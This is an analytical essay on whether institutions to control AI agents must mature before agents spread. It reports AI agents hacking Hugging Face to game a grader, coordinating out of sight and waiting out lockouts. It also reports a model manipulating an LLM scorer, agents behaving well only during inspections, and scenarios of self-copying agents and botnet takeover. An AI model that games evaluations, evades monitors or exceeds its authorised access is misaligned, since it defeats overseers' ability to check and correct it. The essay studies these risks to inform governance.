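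Rosenbacke and colleagues offer evidence against waiting for everyone to agree. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control, including football referees and the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices move too fast. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. However, a list of well-known mechanisms probably omits rules that one party adopted and then dropped because its rivals did not follow. The finding is also about how mechanisms start, while the second premise is about what they must cover to work. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a contract, an independent body and a law to follow the first voluntary step.

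Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure. This does little to support the second premise, because the actors in question are developers, cloud companies and others in the supply chain, and one government could oblige them to work together. For risks that cross borders, Casper and colleagues recommend coalitions of companies or countries.

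The second premise therefore seems right about self-copying agents but too strong about commercial ones. A coalition of large markets could remove most of the profit from agents that deceive its citizens. Some pressure would remain, because a firm whose government tolerates ruthless agents could use them to win business in third countries. Its competitors would then demand the same freedom. The coalition would have a reason to grow, but its rules would still have some use in the meantime.

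### Can inspectors keep up?

Even an institution with all these powers might have too few inspectors. Take the evasive agents from the earlier example, which spread 5% faster per generation than candid ones, and let a generation last a month. Inspectors catch an evasive agent with probability *d* each month, and its owner then loses a share *s* of everything the agent gained that month. On average, evasive agents now grow 1.05 × (1 − *d* × *s*) times as fast as candid ones. They lose ground if this is below 1, which means:

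*d × s > 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 4.8%*

Suppose an inspectorate can check 10,000 agents a month, picks them at random and takes half the gains of each evasive agent it finds.

| Number of agents | Share checked each month | Average loss to evasive agents | Advantage left to evasive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20% | 10% | −5.5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5% | −0.25% |
| 200,000 | 5% | 2.5% | +2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.5% | +4.5% |

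The inspectorate can cope with up to about 105,000 agents. At 100,000, it barely copes, and the odds that a given agent is evasive would take 23 years to halve. At a million, even a fine of a full month's gains would be too small, and it would have to be nearly five months' gains. A fine equal to the extra profit from evasion would work only if inspectors caught every evader.

The calculation assumes that a check always exposes evasiveness, that every owner can pay, and that an agent's spread slows in proportion to the gains it loses. Real inspectors could do better than random checks by following up complaints and incident reports. Hammond and colleagues also expect many agents to run on a few similar models, so one discovery could expose the same fault in thousands of copies, though not faults that come from each owner's instructions. But some AI systems can tell when they are being tested,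 which Casper and colleagues list among the problems for safety testing, so an agent could escape detection by behaving well only during inspections.

The most important assumption is that the number of checks stays fixed. It could instead grow with the number of agents, because AI systems could carry out the checks and a fee on each registered agent could pay for them. With half the gains at stake, inspectors need to check about 9.5% of agents a month, however many there are. If they can keep checking that share, growth in the number of agents is not by itself a reason to build the institution first.

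However, automated inspectors can be fooled in ways that people cannot. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on documents that mentioned how to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would receive the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, although nobody had asked it to, and got scores of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. When told that a person would score them, it never tried. An inspectorate therefore cannot simply buy more AI and assume that its detection rate will hold. The documents had taught the model the trick, so the experiment does not show how often agents would attack an inspector without such training.

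Only registered agents can be charged a fee, which is a better argument for starting early. An institution that registers agents from the beginning can grow as their number does, while one that starts when there are already a million must first find them. Chan and colleagues make a similar case for the early introduction of agent channels, which are separate entrances to online services that a provider could close if a malicious program spread among agents. In early 2025 agents struggled with websites designed for people, so their owners had a reason to prefer a simpler entrance. Chan and colleagues warned that this reason might not last, and agents have since become much better at using ordinary websites.

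### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early also means acting with little knowledge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Institutions that mature before agents spread may likewise be prepared for the wrong problems.

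The Hugging Face break-in supports this worry. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez notes that his list of places to interrupt an agent omits this channel, and that none of the laws he surveyed covers it. Even a thorough halting law drafted in June 2026 would probably have missed it.

Governments mostly learned how to regulate older technologies through experience. The US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893, decades after railways had spread across the country. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Laws against spam came after spam had filled people's inboxes.

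Regulators of trains and airliners could find the operators when they needed to. A railway cannot move its tracks abroad, and governments began registering aircraft early. The Paris Convention of 1919 required aircraft on international flights to carry registration marks when airlines barely existed. Governments could see why it would help to know who owned each aircraft without having to predict how aircraft would crash.

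The same reasoning applies to some of the functions needed for AI agents. Identifying agents requires little foresight, and incident reporting lets regulators learn about harms they did not foresee. Limiting self-copying requires knowing how agents might spread, but not what they would do afterwards. Müller and colleagues similarly argue that the routes by which new animal diseases reach people were known before the Covid-19 pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes.

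They also invoke the precautionary principle, which says that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle helps less with Collingridge's dilemma, because it is hard to tell which measures are cost-effective before the technology's effects are known.

Other functions depend more on experience. Courts need actual cases to decide how much care an agent's owner should take, so much of liability law will have to come later. A power to halt agents depends partly on experience. Perez suggests emergency orders that give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the authority shows that they are still necessary. These limits would reduce the damage from a mistaken order, even if lawmakers had anticipated the wrong emergencies.

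General functions can also lock in early mistakes. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic, lets any network announce a route without proof that it is valid. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out false routes and brought the site down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that can verify routes. Chan and colleagues explain that a network can lose traffic by leaving a common protocol, and may benefit only once enough others have moved. An insecure ID system for agents could be just as hard to replace.

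Early certification can also give people false confidence. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A register of agents could mislead people in the same way if nobody checked the entries.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI agents, this favours a limited release over waiting until every institution is mature. Courts and inspectors could learn from tens of thousands of registered agents while there were still few enough to check. But some harms may not appear in a population that small. Hammond and colleagues note that gradual changes in a network of agents can suddenly alter how the whole network behaves.

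## Could the spread of AI agents be reversed?

A limited release is a safe way to learn only if governments could later take it back. The third premise, that coordination is far harder to impose once agents have spread, assumes that they mostly could not. Four different obstacles could stand in their way:

- **Technical:** nobody can recall copies of a model once its files are public.
- **Economic:** firms and services come to depend on agents.
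- **Political:** owners and users defend their agents.
- **Evolutionary:** agents that people no longer choose to copy keep themselves going.

These obstacles don't always occur together. A company's booking agent might be expensive to give up but easy to switch off. Nobody would miss an abandoned agent that copied itself between hacked computers, but nobody could find every copy to shut it down.

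### How far have agents spread?

The best figures are for Muse, Meta's personal agent. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in a month and a half. About 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, use it on any given day. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200.

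OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Previously, they had required a $100 plan. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers. The number of people with a Dot can't be higher than the number of subscribers, and may be far lower.

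Counts of agents in business depend heavily on the definition. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by a software vendor, 51% of respondents reported having agents in live use, but only 24% had deployed anything that ChapsVision would call a true agent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, in which 12% were expanding their use of agents in IT, the highest figure for any business function, and 3% were doing so in manufacturing.

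A single company runs all ten million Muse agents and could withdraw them all. Most other commercial agents have also depended on a few companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of prominent agents, found that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have stopped almost every agent in the index. These three companies already have less control over agents, because Muse runs on Meta's own models and open-weight models have become good enough to power agents.

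### Can anyone recall an open-weight model?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Of the four obstacles, this one has the strongest evidence, because it follows directly from how files work. How much it matters depends on what the models can do.

For each major open-weight model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Cybersecurity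 is the skill that an agent running on stolen computers would need most.

If a new proprietary model turns out to have a dangerous ability, governments have roughly three to seven months before an open-weight model is likely to match it. They may have somewhat longer if the developer finds the problem before release, because Raschka counts only models that the public can use.

Governments could forbid further open-weight releases above some level of ability. This would limit how capable the available copies could become but leave the existing ones in place. The burden would fall on lawful users, including those who cannot afford proprietary models or do not want to send their data to a foreign company. Mozilla notes that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Because developers can postpone a release but cannot take one back, waiting has some value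 even when the danger is uncertain.

However, a model file does nothing until someone runs it, and running a leading model takes expensive hardware. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they need 550 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has about 16. Holding them would take at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they could draw nearly five kilowatts, about as much as two kettles running continuously.

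For this reason, many people who use open-weight models rent computing from a hosting firm. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such firm, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. Governments could stop much of the use of open-weight models by ordering a few hosting firms to stop running them, without having to find downloaded copies.

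Newer models also displace many old ones that no authority could recall. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues maintain that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think more recent models such as Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic rich. Copies of R1 still exist, but businesses have little reason to run them.

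Competition from better models drives out only the old agents that need customers. A fraudster can keep using an old model as long as it still fools people. This process also depends on better models continuing to appear, so a long pause in development would keep old models competitive for longer.

The hardware barrier is falling too. Zuckerberg expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to OpenAI figures reported by Forlini. A model that costs less to run is not always smaller, but if memory needs also fell tenfold, a model as good as Ergo would fit into 55 gigabytes. A powerful desktop computer can hold that much, so its owner could run the model without a hosting firm.

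### Would people give their agents up?

Economic dependence is harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, or about $500 per resident. This suggests that people could soon lose a lot if agents were withdrawn, though the figure includes chatbots and image generators and doesn't separate out the value of agents.

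The McKinsey figures suggest that few businesses had reorganised around agents by mid-2026. A firm that still employs people who know the work can return it to them, but one that dismissed them two years ago has to recruit and train replacements, and its suppliers may have to do the same. The cost of withdrawing agents can therefore keep rising even when their number does not. Governments could reduce this cost by giving long notice and by requiring essential services to keep a way of operating without agents, though firms would then lose part of the savings they adopted agents for.

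The only test so far was a small one, when Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models in June 2026. Its customers could switch to a rival's models. They couldn't do that if governments withdrew agents in general, so the episode is weak evidence of how disruptive a general withdrawal would be.

The political obstacle to a recall would be the people who earn money from agents or like using them. Meta expects Muse to bring in more per American user than its existing apps, which already earn several hundred dollars a year from each. Some of that income would be fees that businesses pay on purchases Muse helps to make, so shops could also lose sales if the agents disappeared. Meta would also have an argument of principle against a recall, because Zuckerberg argues that widely shared AI is safer, with "balance of power as the foundation for safety".

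The evidence here is mostly inference from these interests, because mass-market personal agents are only a few months old. Public opinion could also turn against agents after a serious accident. Governments can often avoid a fight over withdrawing agents by changing them instead. A single update from Meta could alter the behaviour of ten million Muses overnight, and their users would keep them. The update might make the agents less profitable, but that would be a much smaller loss than withdrawing them.

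An update would deal with many dishonest sales agents, but not with an open-weight agent whose owner refuses to install it. Meta is also preparing a version of Muse whose contents even Meta cannot see. The company could presumably still switch off those agents, but would find it harder to tell which were misbehaving.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Evolution would be an obstacle to reversing the spread of AI agents only if agents could survive without anyone choosing to run them. Some AI systems have copied themselves in laboratory tests, but no self-sustaining population is known outside the laboratory. The closest to a real case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but it involved agents that OpenAI had launched.

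The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI shared over a thousand full transcripts, but it set the period they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report.

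OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them made contact through a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. A new behaviour can evidently spread through a group of agents within hours, without any of them needing to reproduce.

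The agents' apparent motive was to pass their test. Some had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had found another way to produce the right answers. But they believed an automated grader would check how they got the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the others.

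Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some noticed they had lost access and decided to wait for it to return. The trouble inside OpenAI's own systems went on until about 20 July, according to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026).

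The attack was reversible because the agents depended on someone else's computers. They could not pay for their own computing or launch their own successors, so their owner could stop them all by shutting down the test runs. OpenAI was unusually well placed to do this because it had built the models and ran the servers.

Even so, OpenAI was slow to get control. Leech and Fraser report that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. On 6 July the company replaced the system that hosted one of the boards, which erased its messages. It began new test runs the following day, and within about 20 hours the new agents were communicating too. Deleting one group of agents achieves little if the next group comes from the same models and works under the same conditions.

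One episode also resembled inheritance. An agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger computing budget, which then directed hundreds of others. No person approved the transfer. Inheritance is one part of ecosystem selection, but the agents did not reproduce, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents that had evolved by escaping deletion would probably be harder to remove, because those that let themselves be deleted would have left no copies.

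### How good is the comparison with computer worms?

Boudry expects an arms race with runaway AI rather than a catastrophe, partly because computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, never took over the internet. Worms have had billions of computers to attack since the 1980s, and some kept changing their form. Boudry also agreed with a reader of his blog that every processor belongs to someone who wants to use it, so a runaway AI system would constantly be fighting its hosts' security.

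In some ways AI agents should be easier to stop than worms. A worm can be tiny and run unnoticed on almost any computer, whereas a copy of Ergo would need hundreds of gigabytes of memory and a noticeable amount of electricity. Relatively few machines could hold it, and most of those are in data centres whose owners rent them out by the hour. An agent could run a small control program on an ordinary computer and use a model hosted elsewhere, but then the hosting firm could cut it off.

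In other ways, agents should be harder to stop than worms. A typical worm spreads through security holes that its author chose in advance, so software companies can stop it by closing those holes, but an agent can look for another way in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran into several obstacles, discussed them and found ways around them. A capable agent might also earn money for someone who hides it, while people have no use for most worms.

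In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could seize the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right about the best models, and open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, anyone could download a model with this ability by sometime between September 2027 and April 2028. But his forecast is a worry rather than a calculation, and defenders will also have better AI by then.

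The worms in Boudry's comparison have not taken over the internet, but nobody has got rid of them either. Conficker was still infecting computers more than ten years after it appeared, despite the joint effort to contain it. Companies and governments pay for security software and staff every year to keep such programs in check. The history of worms is evidence for the third premise, since their spread was never reversed, but it is also evidence that irreversible spread need not be a catastrophe. Supporters of delay need to show that agents would do far more damage than worms, and their best evidence is that agents can adapt.

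In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry finds some reassurance in biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and viruses often become less deadly over time. He expects that people will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs" to hunt the wild ones. But a population can survive a parasite and still suffer badly, so his examples are more reassuring about extinction than about the harm of living with runaway agents.

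### Early and late eradication

Invasive species give a better idea of how quickly the chance of removal can disappear. *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (2002), by the botanists Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn, covers 53 infestations of foreign weeds that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000.

| Size of infestation | Outcome of eradication |
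|---|---|
| Under 1 hectare | Usually succeeded |
| 1 to 100 hectares | Succeeded in about a third of cases |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | Succeeded in about a quarter of cases |
| Over 1,000 hectares | Very unlikely with realistic resources |

Costs also rose steeply with the size of the infestation. Rejmánek and Pitcairn warned that once an infestation is too large to eradicate, people usually have to pay indefinitely to contain it. Size is only a rough guide to how early a campaign started, because some weeds spread faster than others. Many campaigns against the larger infestations were also still under way, so some may have succeeded later.

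Whether defenders can eliminate a runaway AI agent may depend on how many copies exist when they start deleting them. Suppose the copies double every week and defenders can delete 1,000 a week. They can eliminate the agent if they start when there are fewer than 1,000 copies, but above that number it replaces copies faster than they can delete them. A single copy takes about ten weeks to become 1,000. Being able to delete 10,000 a week would give defenders only about three more weeks, so noticing the agent a month earlier would help more than having ten times the capacity. Defenders could avoid having a deadline only if they expanded their capacity as fast as the agent multiplied, perhaps by using AI themselves.

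Late eradication sometimes works. In 2018 conservationists announced that they had cleared the rats from South Georgia, a remote island in the South Atlantic, roughly two centuries after ships brought them there. They dropped poisoned bait from helicopters over every infested area, and the surrounding ocean kept new rats from arriving. The internet has no such barrier, and a copy of an agent on an unplugged disk could restart the population years later, although it might then face defenders who had learned to stop it.

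The third premise is therefore plausible for self-copying agents, and there could be only weeks to act. But fairly little has to be ready that early: people who can detect the first unauthorised copies, and hosting firms that will shut them down at once. There is more time with commercial agents, because governments can still change or withdraw them while a few companies run most of them, though doing so becomes more disruptive with each year of dependence. It also becomes harder as owners move their agents onto open-weight models and their own hardware.

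## How long do international institutions take to mature?

The fourth premise is that institutions will not be ready before agents spread too widely to recall. Nobody can check this prediction yet, but the history of earlier institutions shows how long governments usually take to police a danger after recognising it.

The table covers eight attempts. A danger counts as recognised once scientists or governments raised it as a matter for international action. The last date is the year when inspectors first checked compliance or members first applied a penalty, which is an easier test than full maturity.

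| Institution | Danger recognised | Agreement signed | In force | First working checks or penalties | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for nuclear energy | 1945 | Never | Never | Never | – |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1945 | 1956 | 1957 | 1962 | 17 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 | 14 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | Never | – |
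| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 | 29 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | 1990 | 16 |
| High Seas Treaty | 2004 | 2023 | 2026 | Not yet | 22 so far |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2020 | Adopted 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | 6 so far |

Four of the eight institutions reached the last stage, and they took between 14 and 29 years. Bargaining before anyone signed an agreement took up 59 of their combined 76 years. The first working checks or penalties followed within three to six years of signing.

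The starting dates are debatable. The IAEA's 17 years become 9 if counted from President Eisenhower's proposal for an agency in 1953. The 29 years for chemical weapons become 72 if counted from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use but not their possession.

### Nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for trying to finish an institution before a technology spreads is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, a UN authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, beginning with uranium mines, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a breach. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first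 American test.

The IAEA was much weaker. At first its inspectors could check only the materials and plants that a country had agreed to put under IAEA supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material, but in practice inspectors still looked mainly at what governments declared.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved stronger inspection powers, the Additional Protocol, which binds only the countries that accept it. If maturity means being able to catch a country determined to cheat, the treaty took at least 39 years to mature, rather than 14.

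### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention in only four years. Britain proposed it in 1968, and in 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military value. The convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no international body could send anyone to check. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the country had kept up a weapons programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

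The Chemical Weapons Convention took 21 years longer than the Biological Weapons Convention to reach signature, largely because governments insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union did not accept short-notice searches of suspicious sites until 1987. The convention could not take effect until two years after it opened for signature, which left time to recruit and train inspectors. They began work within weeks of it taking effect.

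### The ozone layer, the high seas and pandemics

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol was signed thirteen years later. It needed only eleven countries to ratify it before taking effect, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. From 1990 its members banned CFC imports from countries that had not joined. The first formal rulings against members that exceeded their limits, including Russia, came in 1995. The protocol supports the idea that a coalition of large markets can start without every country and put pressure on the rest.

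The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, took nineteen years to get from a UN working group to signature. Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement only five years after Covid-19 appeared, but they left one of the hardest questions, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex. The agreement could not open for signature until they had agreed on the annex.

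### Why do the intervals differ?

Agreement is easier when it requires only a few parties. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987. The inspections began less than seven months after the signing, although the two governments had been negotiating on and off since 1981.

The time also depends on how much the parties have to give up. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. Nixon gave up biological weapons that his generals hardly wanted.

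Some breaches are also easier to find than others. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records, but a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look just like one that makes vaccines.

Finally, a recent shock can make governments act faster. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. How much the discovery sped them up is uncertain, because governments had signed a framework convention two months before the report, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole.

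AI has one of these advantages. A handful of companies in the United States and China build the best models, so an agreement on frontier training would need only a few parties. Compliance would be expensive, because those companies expect enormous profits from going faster. It is also difficult to verify, even for large training runs, and more so for agents on privately owned hardware. An agreement on frontier training might therefore resemble the missile treaty, at least in the number of parties, while an agreement on agents would have more in common with the Biological Weapons Convention.

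### Failures that few people remember

The table probably makes institutions look faster and stronger than they usually are, because people remember the treaties that worked. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, but governments have never begun serious negotiations on the text.

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other areas, enforcement was the only design feature that showed some potential to make treaties more effective. The review measured the effects of treaties rather than how quickly they work, but it suggests that many never mature.

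Treaty dates can also overstate how long an institution takes to become useful, because part of it can work before the treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have refused. Its monitoring stations nevertheless detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. A body that monitors AI could likewise start before governments agree on penalties, though AI activity may be easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

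### What has AI governance achieved since 2023?

For AI institutions, a reasonable starting point is November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They have since created several bodies and agreements. The table compares these with the three abilities that make an institution mature.

| Institution | Begun or agreed | Can it detect breaches? | Can it rule on them? | Can it enforce its rulings? |
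|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institutes | From 2023 | Partly: they test models, mostly with developers' consent | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | Partly: members report on themselves | No: members discuss the reports | No: it relies on national law |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 2025 | Partly: the panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect | No | No |
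| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Only what one side chooses to report | No | No |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Partly: through company teams and outside auditors | Only within each company | No |

AI governance has moved quickly compared with the older cases. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature less than a year after the Bletchley summit. But it exempts national security and lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it was quick to negotiate partly because it requires little. The European Union's AI Act has stronger powers, including fines for developers, but it covers only the EU market, and the EU has postponed some of the Act's requirements.

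According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN panel, a group of scientists who advise governments, published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The brief came quickly for a UN body, but it described a breach that others had found.

So far, detecting incidents has depended heavily on the AI companies themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. An inspectorate that relied on such reports would not have learned of incidents at companies that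 did not look for them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, tries to make companies look. It takes its name from President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
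2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Amazon and the Chinese developers did not. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the board, but if the board does nothing, the accord gives no one else the power to act.

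The accord's supporters disagree about what should follow. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that companies are accepting responsibility. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation to require independent testing and limit the speed of development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Voluntary rules can become law. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that this happened with banking supervision, which began as an agreement among the banks it covered. But the accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

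### Does the US–China hotline work?

The incident channel matters more for coordination because it connects the two countries that any agreement on frontier AI would need. The governments announced it at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that Washington refers to "SI incidents" and Beijing to "AI incidents".

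The difference in terms is harmless if both sides mean the same events, but they have not published a definition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the talks are also meant to share testing methods. Yet two days before the leaders met again in November, the two governments still had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

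The hotline between Washington and Moscow was working ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had shown how dangerously slow the two governments' messages were. The governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 that specified the equipment and the cable's route, and the line was ready by the end of August. A similar channel for AI incidents could be set up as quickly, but it would only carry messages. Washington could use it to warn Beijing that an American agent was running out of control on Chinese servers, but Beijing would still have to decide what to do.

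The November summit in Shenzhen produced little more that anyone could enforce. The leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Shortly before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. On the day of the summit, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

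### How much time is left?

If international AI governance takes as long as the four cases that achieved working checks or penalties, counting from 2023, it will have them between 2037 and 2052. If governments sign a strong treaty in 2027, skipping the years of bargaining, the same cases suggest 2030 to 2033. Whether these dates are too late depends on how fast AI develops.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very little time before AI surpasses human experts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform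 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being plausible. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They then tried several ways of projecting this forward:

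| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

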